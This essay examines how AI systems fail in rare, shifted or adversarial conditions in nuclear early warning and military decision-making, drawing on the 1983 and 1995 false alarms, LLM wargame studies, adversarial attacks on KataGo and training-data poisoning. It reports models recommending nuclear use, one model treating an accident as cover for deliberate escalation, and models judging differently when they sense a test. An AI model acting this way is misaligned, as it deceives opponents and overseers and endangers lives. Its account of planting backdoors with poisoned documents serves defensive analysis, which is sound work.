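The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with a rare alignment of the sun, a satellite and an American missile base. The Soviet Union's Oko early-warning satellites, which had recently entered service, detected the infrared light from missile exhaust. Soviet engineers knew that reflected sunlight could cause false alarms and had designed the system to prevent them. As Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, the satellites viewed American missile fields at a grazing angle.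 A rising missile would stand out against black space, and sunlight reflected from clouds would have to pass through a long stretch of air, which would absorb much of it. This angle also meant that the satellites could not see a missile during roughly the first minute of its flight.

Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was almost 32,000 kilometers above northern Europe, and a straight line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have reached the sun. Forden and colleagues infer that there were high clouds over the base. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the equinox the angles allowed these clouds to reflect it toward the satellite like mirrors. They were so high that there was little air above them to absorb the light. The satellite's grazing view was supposed to suppress sunlight, but it made this reflection possible. As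 different clouds reflected sunlight, the system reported one launch and then four more.

Petrov, the officer on duty, had about ten minutes to decide whether the attack was real, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). The alerts went to the General Staff automatically, but it was his job to judge them, and he reported a false alarm.

Petrov had information that the program lacked. He had learned in briefings that an American first strike would be massive, and five missiles made no sense as the start of a nuclear war. He also helped to maintain Oko's software and knew its faults. The policy institute Chatham House reports that the console gave the warning the highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he did not think the system could justify that rating under the conditions. Ground radar showed no missiles, but this was weak evidence at first. Forden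 and colleagues put the possible warning time at about 15 minutes from radar and 30 from satellites. On those figures, real missiles would not have appeared on radar until after Petrov's ten minutes had run out.

Petrov's reasoning was good but not certain to be right, and he later put the odds at 50/50. An attack can sensibly open with a few missiles. In 1995, Russian radar operators saw a single Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American missile, and one such missile could have blinded their radars before a larger attack. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* also raises the possibility of the reflection producing hundreds of apparent launches, in which case Petrov's best argument would have supported the alarm.

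Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war by himself. Several levels of command stood between him and any launch order, and Chatham House describes the Soviet posture as probably launch under attack, not launch on warning. His judgment still mattered because confirming the alarm would have given frightened leaders a false report at a very tense time.

Oko used rules written by engineers, not learned from data. After the incident, they rewrote the program to filter out such reflections. A learned detector might have picked up differences between a reflection and a missile that no engineer had thought to specify, or it might have made the same mistake.

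Forden thinks this may have been the first such alignment since the system began operating the previous year. If so, even a detector trained on everything the satellites had recorded would have had no example of it. Warning systems collect far more data on ordinary events. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reports that American officers held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year about possible missile signals in 1979 and 1980, and judged fewer than 100 a year potentially threatening to North America. Training on thousands of routine signals would not necessarily teach a detector anything about sunlight reflecting off clouds over Montana.

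### Would people do better?

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, argue that a learned system can match or beat people on average and still fail in ways that people would not. Training fits a mathematical function to examples, and the function then gives the most likely output based on those examples. It is usually accurate where examples are plentiful, but where they are sparse, little constrains its output, and it still produces an answer, often with no sign that the answer is a guess. People can draw on common sense and an understanding of causes, so they make errors in different situations.

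One of their examples uses an old riddle in which a surgeon cannot operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. A language model received a version that explicitly called the surgeon the boy's father, and it still answered "mother". The training data presumably contained the usual riddle many times and this version rarely, if ever, so the model gave the familiar answer. Few people who read the question carefully would make that mistake. The example dates from 2025, and newer models may well get it right.

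The argument explains well why learned systems fail where data is sparse. It is less convincing on how often people would succeed in the same cases, because it offers a mechanism and some illustrations but no measured comparison. The claim that whatever is missing from the data will be missing from the model is also too strong if systems can combine what they have learned. Oko's program had no knowledge of nuclear strategy, but a modern language model's training data surely includes writing on the subject, and probably Petrov's own story. Given the number of missiles, such a model could easily produce his argument that five are too few.

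People also misread rare coincidences. Less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace on a night when an American spy plane was flying nearby. According to Chatham House, the two aircraft crossed paths on radar, and the tracking system lost the spy plane and picked up the airliner. Both aircraft had four engines under the wings. A Soviet fighter pilot reported flashing lights on the aircraft, but this did not alarm the controllers on the ground. He was ordered to fire and killed all 269 people on board. Soviet officers had mistaken an unfamiliar situation for a familiar threat, and Oko's program made a similar error later that month. Petrov's success was partly luck, since he was covering for a sick colleague that night.

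Tech Brew's claim that even a newly licensed teenager handles unusual road situations better than a self-driving car is plausible, but it does not show how people and machines compare in a war. It can help that they make different errors, because a person may notice a machine's mistake, as Petrov did. But the person needs a reason to doubt the machine's answer and enough time to act on that doubt.

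### Filling the gaps

A developer who knows that a situation is missing from the data can often add examples of it. Once engineers understood the reflection over Montana, they could have simulated thousands like it, with different clouds and solar angles, and trained a detector on them. Self-driving companies do similar work. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* describes turning unusual driving scenarios into targeted training, though a company's account of its own method is weak evidence of how well it works.

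Simulations can also have gaps. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that current driving models often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they represent rare behavior poorly. It proposes a formula with one or two parameters that describes the long tail of both human and automated driving. This may make simulated traffic more realistic, but the formula can't be used to list every strange object that might appear on a road.

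Developers can also wait for failures and fix each one. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy tail of surprises could make this approach impossible for self-driving cars. Suppose unseen types of situation make up 3 percent of future cases and are all equally common. If there are 30 types, 30 fixes will deal with all of them. If there are three million, a thousand fixes will leave 99.97 percent of those cases unresolved. The Good-Turing estimate is the same 3 percent either way. Progress will be faster if a fix also helps with similar types, but developers can't count on that for types nobody has identified.

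The history of warning systems offers some support for this worry. After the training-tape alarm of 1979, the Pentagon built a separate training facility to prevent the same mistake. Seven months later, a faulty computer chip caused the false alert of 3 June 1980, which Forden cites as evidence that complex organizations find new ways to fail. After its own false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a second view of the missile fields, so that at least one view would be free of reflections. This was better than teaching the program to recognize one particular glint, because it could help with reflections that nobody had yet seen, but it offered no protection against a mistake that looked the same from both angles.

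## Crises unlike the training and test data

A system can also fail in situations that were common in its training data if the world has changed since developers collected it. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases developers used to train or test a system and the cases it processes in use. A crisis can bring new inputs, give familiar signals a new meaning, or change how often threats occur. These changes require different remedies.

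### New inputs, new meanings and new base rates

The simplest change is in the mix of inputs. Suppose a system errs in 1 percent of familiar cases and 30 percent of unfamiliar ones. If 99 percent of the cases in a test are familiar, its average accuracy is 98.7 percent. If a crisis raises the unfamiliar share to 60 percent, average accuracy falls to about 82 percent, even though the system and the difficulty of each kind of case stay the same.

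Familiar inputs can also acquire a new meaning. Carol Kuntz gives an example in *Help Wanted*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A military has an algorithm, trained on images of Russian tanks, that identifies enemy tanks very accurately. The military then fights alongside a partner that also uses Russian tanks. The new images look just like the training images, but some of the tanks are now friendly. The better the algorithm recognizes Russian tanks, the more reliably it will mark the partner's tanks as targets.

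In other cases attacks and harmless events look the same as before, but attacks have become more likely. Bayes' rule then gives a simple correction, with both base rates written as odds:

New odds that an alarm is real = old odds × (new base rate / old base rate)

In the earlier example of a warning system, a crisis raised the chance that an alarm was real from 1 in 10,000 to about 9 percent. A learned detector that reports probabilities would keep reporting 1 in 10,000 until someone corrected it. Developers can cause the opposite error if they train a detector on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, as they may do because real attacks are so scarce. If that detector is 99.9 percent accurate, it will report that each alarm is 99.9 percent likely to be real, when the true peacetime figure is still 1 in 10,000. One multiplication corrects either error, but it is hard to know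 how much more likely an attack has become, and in a crisis a government's advisers often disagree about this.

Crises tend to bring all of these changes together. Past crises were few and involved different weapons, governments and technology, so even a complete record of them would be a poor sample of the next one. Opponents change their behavior, often because they know someone is watching for the old behavior. A military's own forces also leave their peacetime patterns when they disperse aircraft, send submarines to sea or switch off transponders. Kuntz calls the world's movement away from a training database "drift", and her example is a database in which fashionable people still wear skinny jeans. Drift can be much faster in a crisis than in fashion, where it takes years, because an air force can disperse overnight.

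A crisis is also when errors are most likely to lead to fighting, so if distribution shift makes them more frequent then, average accuracy measured in peacetime understates the danger. Some judgments may get easier in a crisis, since governments point more sensors at the opponent and officers pay closer attention, but a developer can't assume that this will offset the effect of distribution shift.

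### A rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Andøya, off the coast of northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Its speed and flight pattern looked to Russian radar operators near Murmansk like those of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. When the rocket's stages separated, they looked like several warheads.

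A lone missile could have been meant to blind Russia's radars, so the alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin. His "nuclear briefcase", the device for authorizing a launch, was activated for the first time, and Russian submarine commanders received orders to prepare for retaliation. A missile fired from the Barents Sea could have reached Russia in about ten minutes. The operators tracked the rocket for eight minutes before determining that it was heading away from Russian airspace. It came down near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch.

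The radar signal caused alarm because it matched a known threat, but it came from a research rocket. The tanks in Kuntz's example also looked familiar but had changed sides. A learned classifier might have detected a small difference between the two rockets, but only if its training data included both. If the data included only the Trident, a more sensitive classifier could have misidentified the research rocket with greater confidence.

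The scientists had notified thirty countries of the launch, including Russia, but the Russian Foreign Ministry never passed the message on to the military. Their letter would have settled the matter, and better analysis of the radar data would not have supplied the same evidence. An AI system with access to both radar data and diplomatic correspondence could have connected the two, but only if an official had entered the letter into the system. This is still a good argument for giving AI broader access to information.

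### Putting language models in charge of invented countries

Real crises are too rare to supply many test cases, so researchers simulate them. In a piece for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, Rautenbach argues for using wargames to find where AI could worsen nuclear decisions. In most of these simulations, language models play national leaders or advise them.

An early example is the study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model played eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Every day, each nation picked from 27 actions, from peace negotiations to nuclear attack, and a language model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral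 situation, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated in some form, according to the policy brief on the study from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The escalation was hard to predict, and in rare cases it ended in the use of nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the most erratic. It was the only one of the five without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards a model for answers that people prefer. All five models are now several generations old.

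The results depend partly on how people set up the model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, which had little safety training. They scored every action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score per nation fell from 6.37 to 3.33 when they turned down the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. When they instead told the model to write private thoughts on de-escalation before acting, the score was 2.76, a drop of 57 percent from the original 6.37.

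With the original settings, the model took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per nation in each game, or about six in total across ten games with eight nations each. With the de-escalation instruction, it took none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the military use of language models are premature. Their results do show that users can easily make a model less aggressive. But if a prompt can change the model's behavior that easily, a careless one could make it more aggressive. Ten games without a nuclear action are also far too few to show that the model would almost never take one.

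### Nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found much higher rates of nuclear use. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced its intended action, and then chose its actual action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war, which scored 1,000 points, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not their scores.

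The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the opponent's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, though this may have been in only two games, because two of the cases involved the same pair of models in the same scenario. Gemini chose it deliberately in one case. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose actions worth 950 and 725 points, and the game raised both to 1,000. Some of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing full-scale war, but the main text is clear that it did not. Payne also separates the accidents from the deliberate choice in *Shall we play a game?*, his summary of the study.

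Payne had built these accidents into the game. With a small probability, the software replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent miscommunication, unauthorized action or technical failure. He reports that 86 percent of the games included at least one such accident. Press accounts have sometimes been unclear that this is a share of games, not of escalations, and that the accidents all came from the game's random number generator rather than from a model's mistake. By a rough calculation, a chance of a little under one in ten per move would produce that figure in games of this length. The 86 percent therefore mostly reflects a setting Payne chose, and it does not measure how often AI systems escalate by accident.

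The models' behavior after an accident is more informative. Only the player whose move the software had changed knew about the change, so the opponent had to guess whether the escalation was intentional. Some models tried to exploit this confusion. In one case Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A real government might do the same, but it could also phone the other side to explain the accident.

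The games also contained a distribution shift, because some scenarios had a deadline and others did not. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 percent. If a military had tested it only in games without a deadline, it would have looked like the most restrained of the three models. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

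Payne's forecasting results bear most directly on tail errors, because a forecast can be checked against what happened, while people can disagree about whether a decision to escalate was a mistake. In the open-ended games, Claude's forecasts were off by only 85 points on average, and GPT-5.2's by 97. But the models sometimes failed badly when an opponent changed its behavior. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On the 19th, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional mobilization, citing GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it did, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. On the second-to-last turn of another game, Claude was far ahead and expected at most a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

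A forecaster who always expects restraint will be right for most of such a game and have a good average, despite being wrong on the one turn that decides it. Payne picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is, and he notes that people make the same kind of mistake. The examples do show that an accurate forecaster can become dangerous when an opponent's behavior changes, without any warning in the forecaster's earlier record.

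### Small changes to the question

League and Dawson (2026) expected to see the same nuclear escalation in their own wargame, described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, but at first did not. In the game, a long-standing border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had become a military crisis. In the first version, the AI players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

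League and Dawson suggest that the objective of the game may drive escalation more than any tendency of the model. Panda and Reddie (2026) offered another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, that the text used to train language models contains far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. Both could be true, because a model may have learned a great deal about coercion and use it only when told to win. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that this can't settle the question. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, which could account for part of the difference.

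*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested such variations on a much larger scale. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models made such recommendations most often when advising North Korea, and the added sentences raised the share for three models.

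The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The researchers shuffled the options each time, so the disagreement may come partly from their order and partly from randomness in the model. In either case, an officer who asks once and acts on the answer might have received a different one by asking again.

Even the language of the prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory. Touchent wrote the prompt in English, used a model to translate it into three other languages, and ran each combination of model and language 30 times. The table shows some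 of the launch rates.

| Model and position in the game | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, far ahead | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, level | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, far ahead | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, far ahead | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Prompts in Japanese made the Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 more restrained, although the effect on Claude Sonnet was small when its side was losing badly. Language had no clear effect on the other five models, which launched in most conditions. In a separate experiment, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear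 weapons associates the weapons more strongly with their victims, which is plausible but hard to check without the training data.

The first of those two figures is perhaps the more worrying. The same model in the same position launched in only 40 percent of runs when the prompt gave no instruction about language. Telling it to write its analysis in English, which it was presumably already using, more than doubled the rate. With the two sides level, Claude Opus never launched in 30 English runs but launched in 30 percent of the Portuguese ones, so a tester who used only English would have missed the risk.

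Models can also answer differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that a single sentence signaling an evaluation changes models' judgments about starting a war. If so, a distribution shift separates every recognizable test from real use, and adding more test questions of the same kind will not remove it.

### Typical behavior and tail errors

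An escalation rate describes a model's behavior in a particular set of scenarios, with particular instructions. Applying it to another setting requires evidence that the difference doesn't matter, and these studies found that it often does. An escalation rate also doesn't measure how often a model makes rare errors. A model that uses nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games is showing its typical behavior in that game, which a tester would discover within the first few runs. A model that behaves well in every test and then makes one disastrous misjudgment in use is a harder problem.

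A response can also be counted as an error only if there is a correct answer to compare it with. Jensen and colleagues provide none for their scenarios, because experts disagree about what a government should do in them. In Touchent's game, launching is the winning move by design, so a model that launches has followed its instructions. Most of these studies measure how aggressive a model is. The chatbot in the Chinese ship incident made a factual error, and none of the games tests for errors such as misreading a cargo list.

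The model that appears most peaceful when judged by its most common answer can also be the most likely to recommend the most extreme action. Of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation, which it did in 58 percent of its answers. It was also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, which it did in 1.9 percent.

The studies provide little evidence about whether people would do better. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame about a US-China conflict in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. But people who know they are playing a game may also use nuclear weapons more freely than a real leader would, so neither group's behavior in a game reliably predicts what it would do in a war.

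There is a strong case that benchmarks can never establish that a model is safe to use in a wargame with real consequences. Such wargames are often open-ended, like those Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Shall We Play a Game?*, and players can invent moves that no test designer thought of. A benchmark covers a fixed list of situations, while the studies above found large effects from deadlines, objectives, languages and even an instruction to reason in English. These factors can also combine. Four languages, two kinds of deadline, ten objectives and nine countries make 720 versions of a single scenario, even without rewording. In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, CSIS similarly criticizes common benchmarks for measuring performance on static questions and not on live, uncertain decisions.

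Benchmarks are still useful. A test can show that a model is dangerous even if it can't show that it is safe. If a model launches nuclear weapons in every test run, for example, a military has good reason to reject it. Benchmarks can also support narrow claims, such as that a model rarely misidentifies a certain type of vehicle in daylight. But it is hard to get from many narrow claims to a general one about how the model will behave in the next crisis.

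### Predicting accuracy for a particular operation

To make the narrow claims more useful, Kuntz argues that AI experts and soldiers should build tools that predict, measure and reduce an algorithm's errors in a particular operation. A soldier in the field needs to know how accurate the algorithm is for the target in front of him, and senior leaders need to know before a campaign how well it will work in that region against that opponent. She suggests a dashboard or decision tree that makes users compare the algorithm's assumptions with the facts of the operation. In her tank example, users would check whether any friendly force uses Russian equipment, and if one does, the military should not use the algorithm there.

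Asking this question before an operation could catch mistakes that the algorithm has no way to detect. The algorithm can't tell from a picture of a Russian-made tank that its owner has joined the coalition, but every planning officer knows it. Asking takes a few minutes beforehand and no time during the operation. Routinely asking the Foreign Ministry about announced rocket launches could have helped in the same way in 1995.

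A checklist of assumptions covers only those that somebody has thought to write down. The engineers who designed the Soviet warning satellites knew about reflected sunlight and believed that the viewing angle would solve the problem, so a checklist based on their knowledge would have marked it as solved. Predicting a system's accuracy also requires data from conditions like those it will face. An estimate for a new opponent in a new region may be little more than an expert's guess, and showing it as a percentage on a dashboard can make it look like a measurement. Kuntz recommends more caution with generative AI. She thinks the military should not use it at all for final targeting and firing decisions, because of the risk of random errors.

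### Letting the system decline to answer

Another remedy is to have the system *abstain*, or give no answer and hand the case to a person. A developer can add a program that scores how much each input differs from the training data, or how uncertain the system is about its answer, and have the system abstain when the score passes a threshold. If the program works well, the system makes fewer errors, but people have more work to do.

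Having an AI system abstain on flagged cases lowers the risk only if people make fewer errors on those cases than the system would, in the time they have left. Suppose a system would get 10 of 100 critical cases wrong, and a program flags six of those ten, along with 18 of the 90 that the system would have judged correctly. People then have to decide 24 cases, and the system makes four errors on the rest. If people err in 10 percent of their cases, the expected total is 6.4 errors. If they are rushed and err in 40 percent, the total is 13.6, more than if the system had decided every case. The break-even point is 25 percent, because the system would have been wrong in six of the 24.

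Flagging unusual inputs doesn't help when a familiar signal has a new meaning. The tanks in Kuntz's example look exactly like the training data, and so, roughly, did the Norwegian rocket. The Chinese ship's manifest presumably looked ordinary. A change in base rates also can't be detected from any single input, although a monitoring program could detect that alarms have become more frequent. Abstention is much more promising for new inputs, but a crisis may produce too many for people to review. If a system receives 1,000 reports a day and flags 1 percent, analysts have ten to review. If a crisis brings 5,000 reports a day and 40 percent look unfamiliar, they have 2,000.

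Current language models rarely decline to answer on their own. In the benchmark of Jensen and colleagues, GLM had the most refusals and failures to answer, with five refusals and slightly more than 200 failures in about 47,600 responses. The prompts asked for an answer, so the models may be able to abstain but seldom do so when someone expects a recommendation. When models do refuse, the reason may have little to do with what they know. Touchent found that several of nine models, Claude Sonnet in particular, would not answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision appeared as a move in a board game. Useful abstention would depend on whether the model has enough evidence rather than on whether the question sounds alarming.

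When a warning system abstains and reports an "unknown object", officers still have to decide how to respond. If they treat the report as a possible attack, each abstention works like a false alarm, and if they ignore it, they may miss a real attack. Someone has to choose the default in advance, and an opponent who learns the choice may try to exploit it. A late abstention also leaves officers less time to assess the object themselves. In 1995, Russian officers needed eight of their ten minutes to establish where the rocket was going. A system that had analyzed the radar track for six minutes before abstaining would have left them with four.

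## Errors that an adversary causes on purpose

An *adversarially induced error* is one that someone causes on purpose by choosing or altering a system's inputs. The sunlight over Montana in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket's resemblance to a Trident were accidental, but an opponent can create similar conditions deliberately. Average accuracy is an even poorer guide to adversarially induced errors than to accidental ones.

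Let p(x) be how often an input x, such as a radar track or a cargo list, turns up without anyone's interference, and let e(x) be the chance that the system gets it wrong. Without an adversary, the expected error rate is an average:

Expected error rate = sum over all inputs of p(x) × e(x)

An adversary chooses the input. If A is the set of inputs that the adversary can both find and produce, the error rate approaches:

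Worst-case error rate = maximum of e(x) over all x in A

The second formula doesn't contain p(x), so the rarity of the bad inputs no longer helps. For the risk of war, e(x)c(x) replaces e(x) in both formulas, because someone who wants a war will look for an error that is both likely and dangerous.

Suppose a classifier errs on one input in a million, and always on the same ones. A military that classifies 1,000 objects a year would expect one error in a thousand years. But an adversary with a copy of the classifier could try 100 random inputs a second. It would have a 63 percent chance of finding an error within a million attempts, which take just under three hours, and a 95 percent chance within three million. Once it finds such an input, the military's system will get it wrong every time the adversary presents it, even though the system's average accuracy on ordinary inputs is still 99.9999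 percent.

Higher accuracy still helps because it makes the search longer. Many errors would also be useless to the adversary, such as confusing two kinds of fishing boat. If only one error in a thousand is useful, the random search takes about four months instead of three hours. But an adversary can often find useful errors much faster than by searching at random, as experiments with the board game Go have shown.

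### Weak players that beat a superhuman program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move, and the paper estimates that at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

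Researchers trained a second program to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. The program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal weights.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

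A new attacker, trained afterwards, found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, the attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the version without the passing rule. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

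Amateurs can beat this attacker, so it does not beat KataGo through general skill at Go. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. If a military set a similar system to refer cases to a person when its confidence was low, the system would not refer a case like this.

A person can learn the same attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone advantage to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, and said he was not confident he could do it consistently. The programs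 in these games were several years apart, but the contrast suggests that KataGo's ordinary playing strength did little to protect it against this attack.

### Three defenses and new attackers

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where the trap was already under way. The original attacker lost all 50 games against a newer version of KataGo, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing power as its original training, and it won 47 percent of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

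Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two other defenses on Go programs. They tested this one on later versions of KataGo. For one of the others, they ran nine rounds in which they trained an attacker to find a weakness in KataGo, then trained KataGo against it. For the other, they built a new Go program using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in case KataGo's older type of network caused the vulnerability. They trained new attackers against each defense.

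| Defense | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022 version) | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on known traps (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known traps (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some form of the ring trap. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but training the programs on one variant did not reliably protect them against the next. Another attacker found a new weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo, which gave away two stones for no good reason and then lost much more. This attacker won 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

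The likely cause, as with many errors in rare situations, is that KataGo has too little data to learn ring-shaped groups well. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' post about these defenses, a reader who identified himself as KataGo's developer explained that such groups seldom arise when KataGo plays itself. The traps also have a vast number of variants, which differ in features such as the size of the ring and what is inside it. The developer has to deal with all of them because an attacker needs to find only one that works.

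Go should have favored the defender, because the attacker can only make legal moves and KataGo had trained against an opponent from the start. But that opponent was a copy of itself, and Tseng and colleagues suggest this may have caused the weakness. If so, systems trained in other ways might have fewer such flaws, or different ones. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) provides some evidence from a card game. Programs that were closely matched against each other scored 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The researchers ran this test only once per defense, so the exact gap is uncertain.

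KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. This is an improvement in ordinary play, and Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that it also protects KataGo against adversaries.

### Decoys, forgeries and poisoned training data

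In a military setting, an adversary can try to change what a system's sensors detect, what documents and media it receives, or what it learns in training.

Decoys and false signals give a system's sensors misleading input. The system may mistake a dummy missile launcher for a real one, or a false radio signal may make it register an aircraft where there is none. Armies fooled people with such tricks long before AI. A learned system adds the danger that an adversary with a copy can test a trick on it until the trick works. If many units use the same model, one successful trick may work on all of them, while a mixed group of human observers is less likely to all be fooled in the same way.

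A system can read false documents or media correctly and still report something untrue. If someone had forged the Chinese ship's manifest to list weapons components, the chatbot could have read it perfectly and produced the same false report. More skill at reading manifests would not have helped, but a more capable system might have noticed that the manifest disagreed with port records, provided the forger had not altered those too.

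An adversary can also *poison* a model by planting documents in its training data. Developers take much of this data from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. They aimed to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

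The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not dilute the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. Attackers therefore may not need to control more of the web as models grow.

A backdoor creates an input with a very high e(x) and a p(x) near zero, so it hardly affects average accuracy. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find it, even if they try similar inputs. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, but similar-looking phrases did not.

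These results don't show that anyone could plant a false judgment about a cargo list. An analyst would notice gibberish at once but might miss a plausible false report. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data weakened the German backdoor. Current leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and an attacker would still have to get the trigger into a prompt at the right moment.

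### Hiding an attack and provoking a war

An enemy preparing an attack wants the other side's warning system to miss it. A third party that wants two other states to fight needs a false alarm, ideally during a crisis. Raising the alarm threshold makes a false alarm harder to cause but an attack easier to hide, so no single threshold is best against both adversaries.

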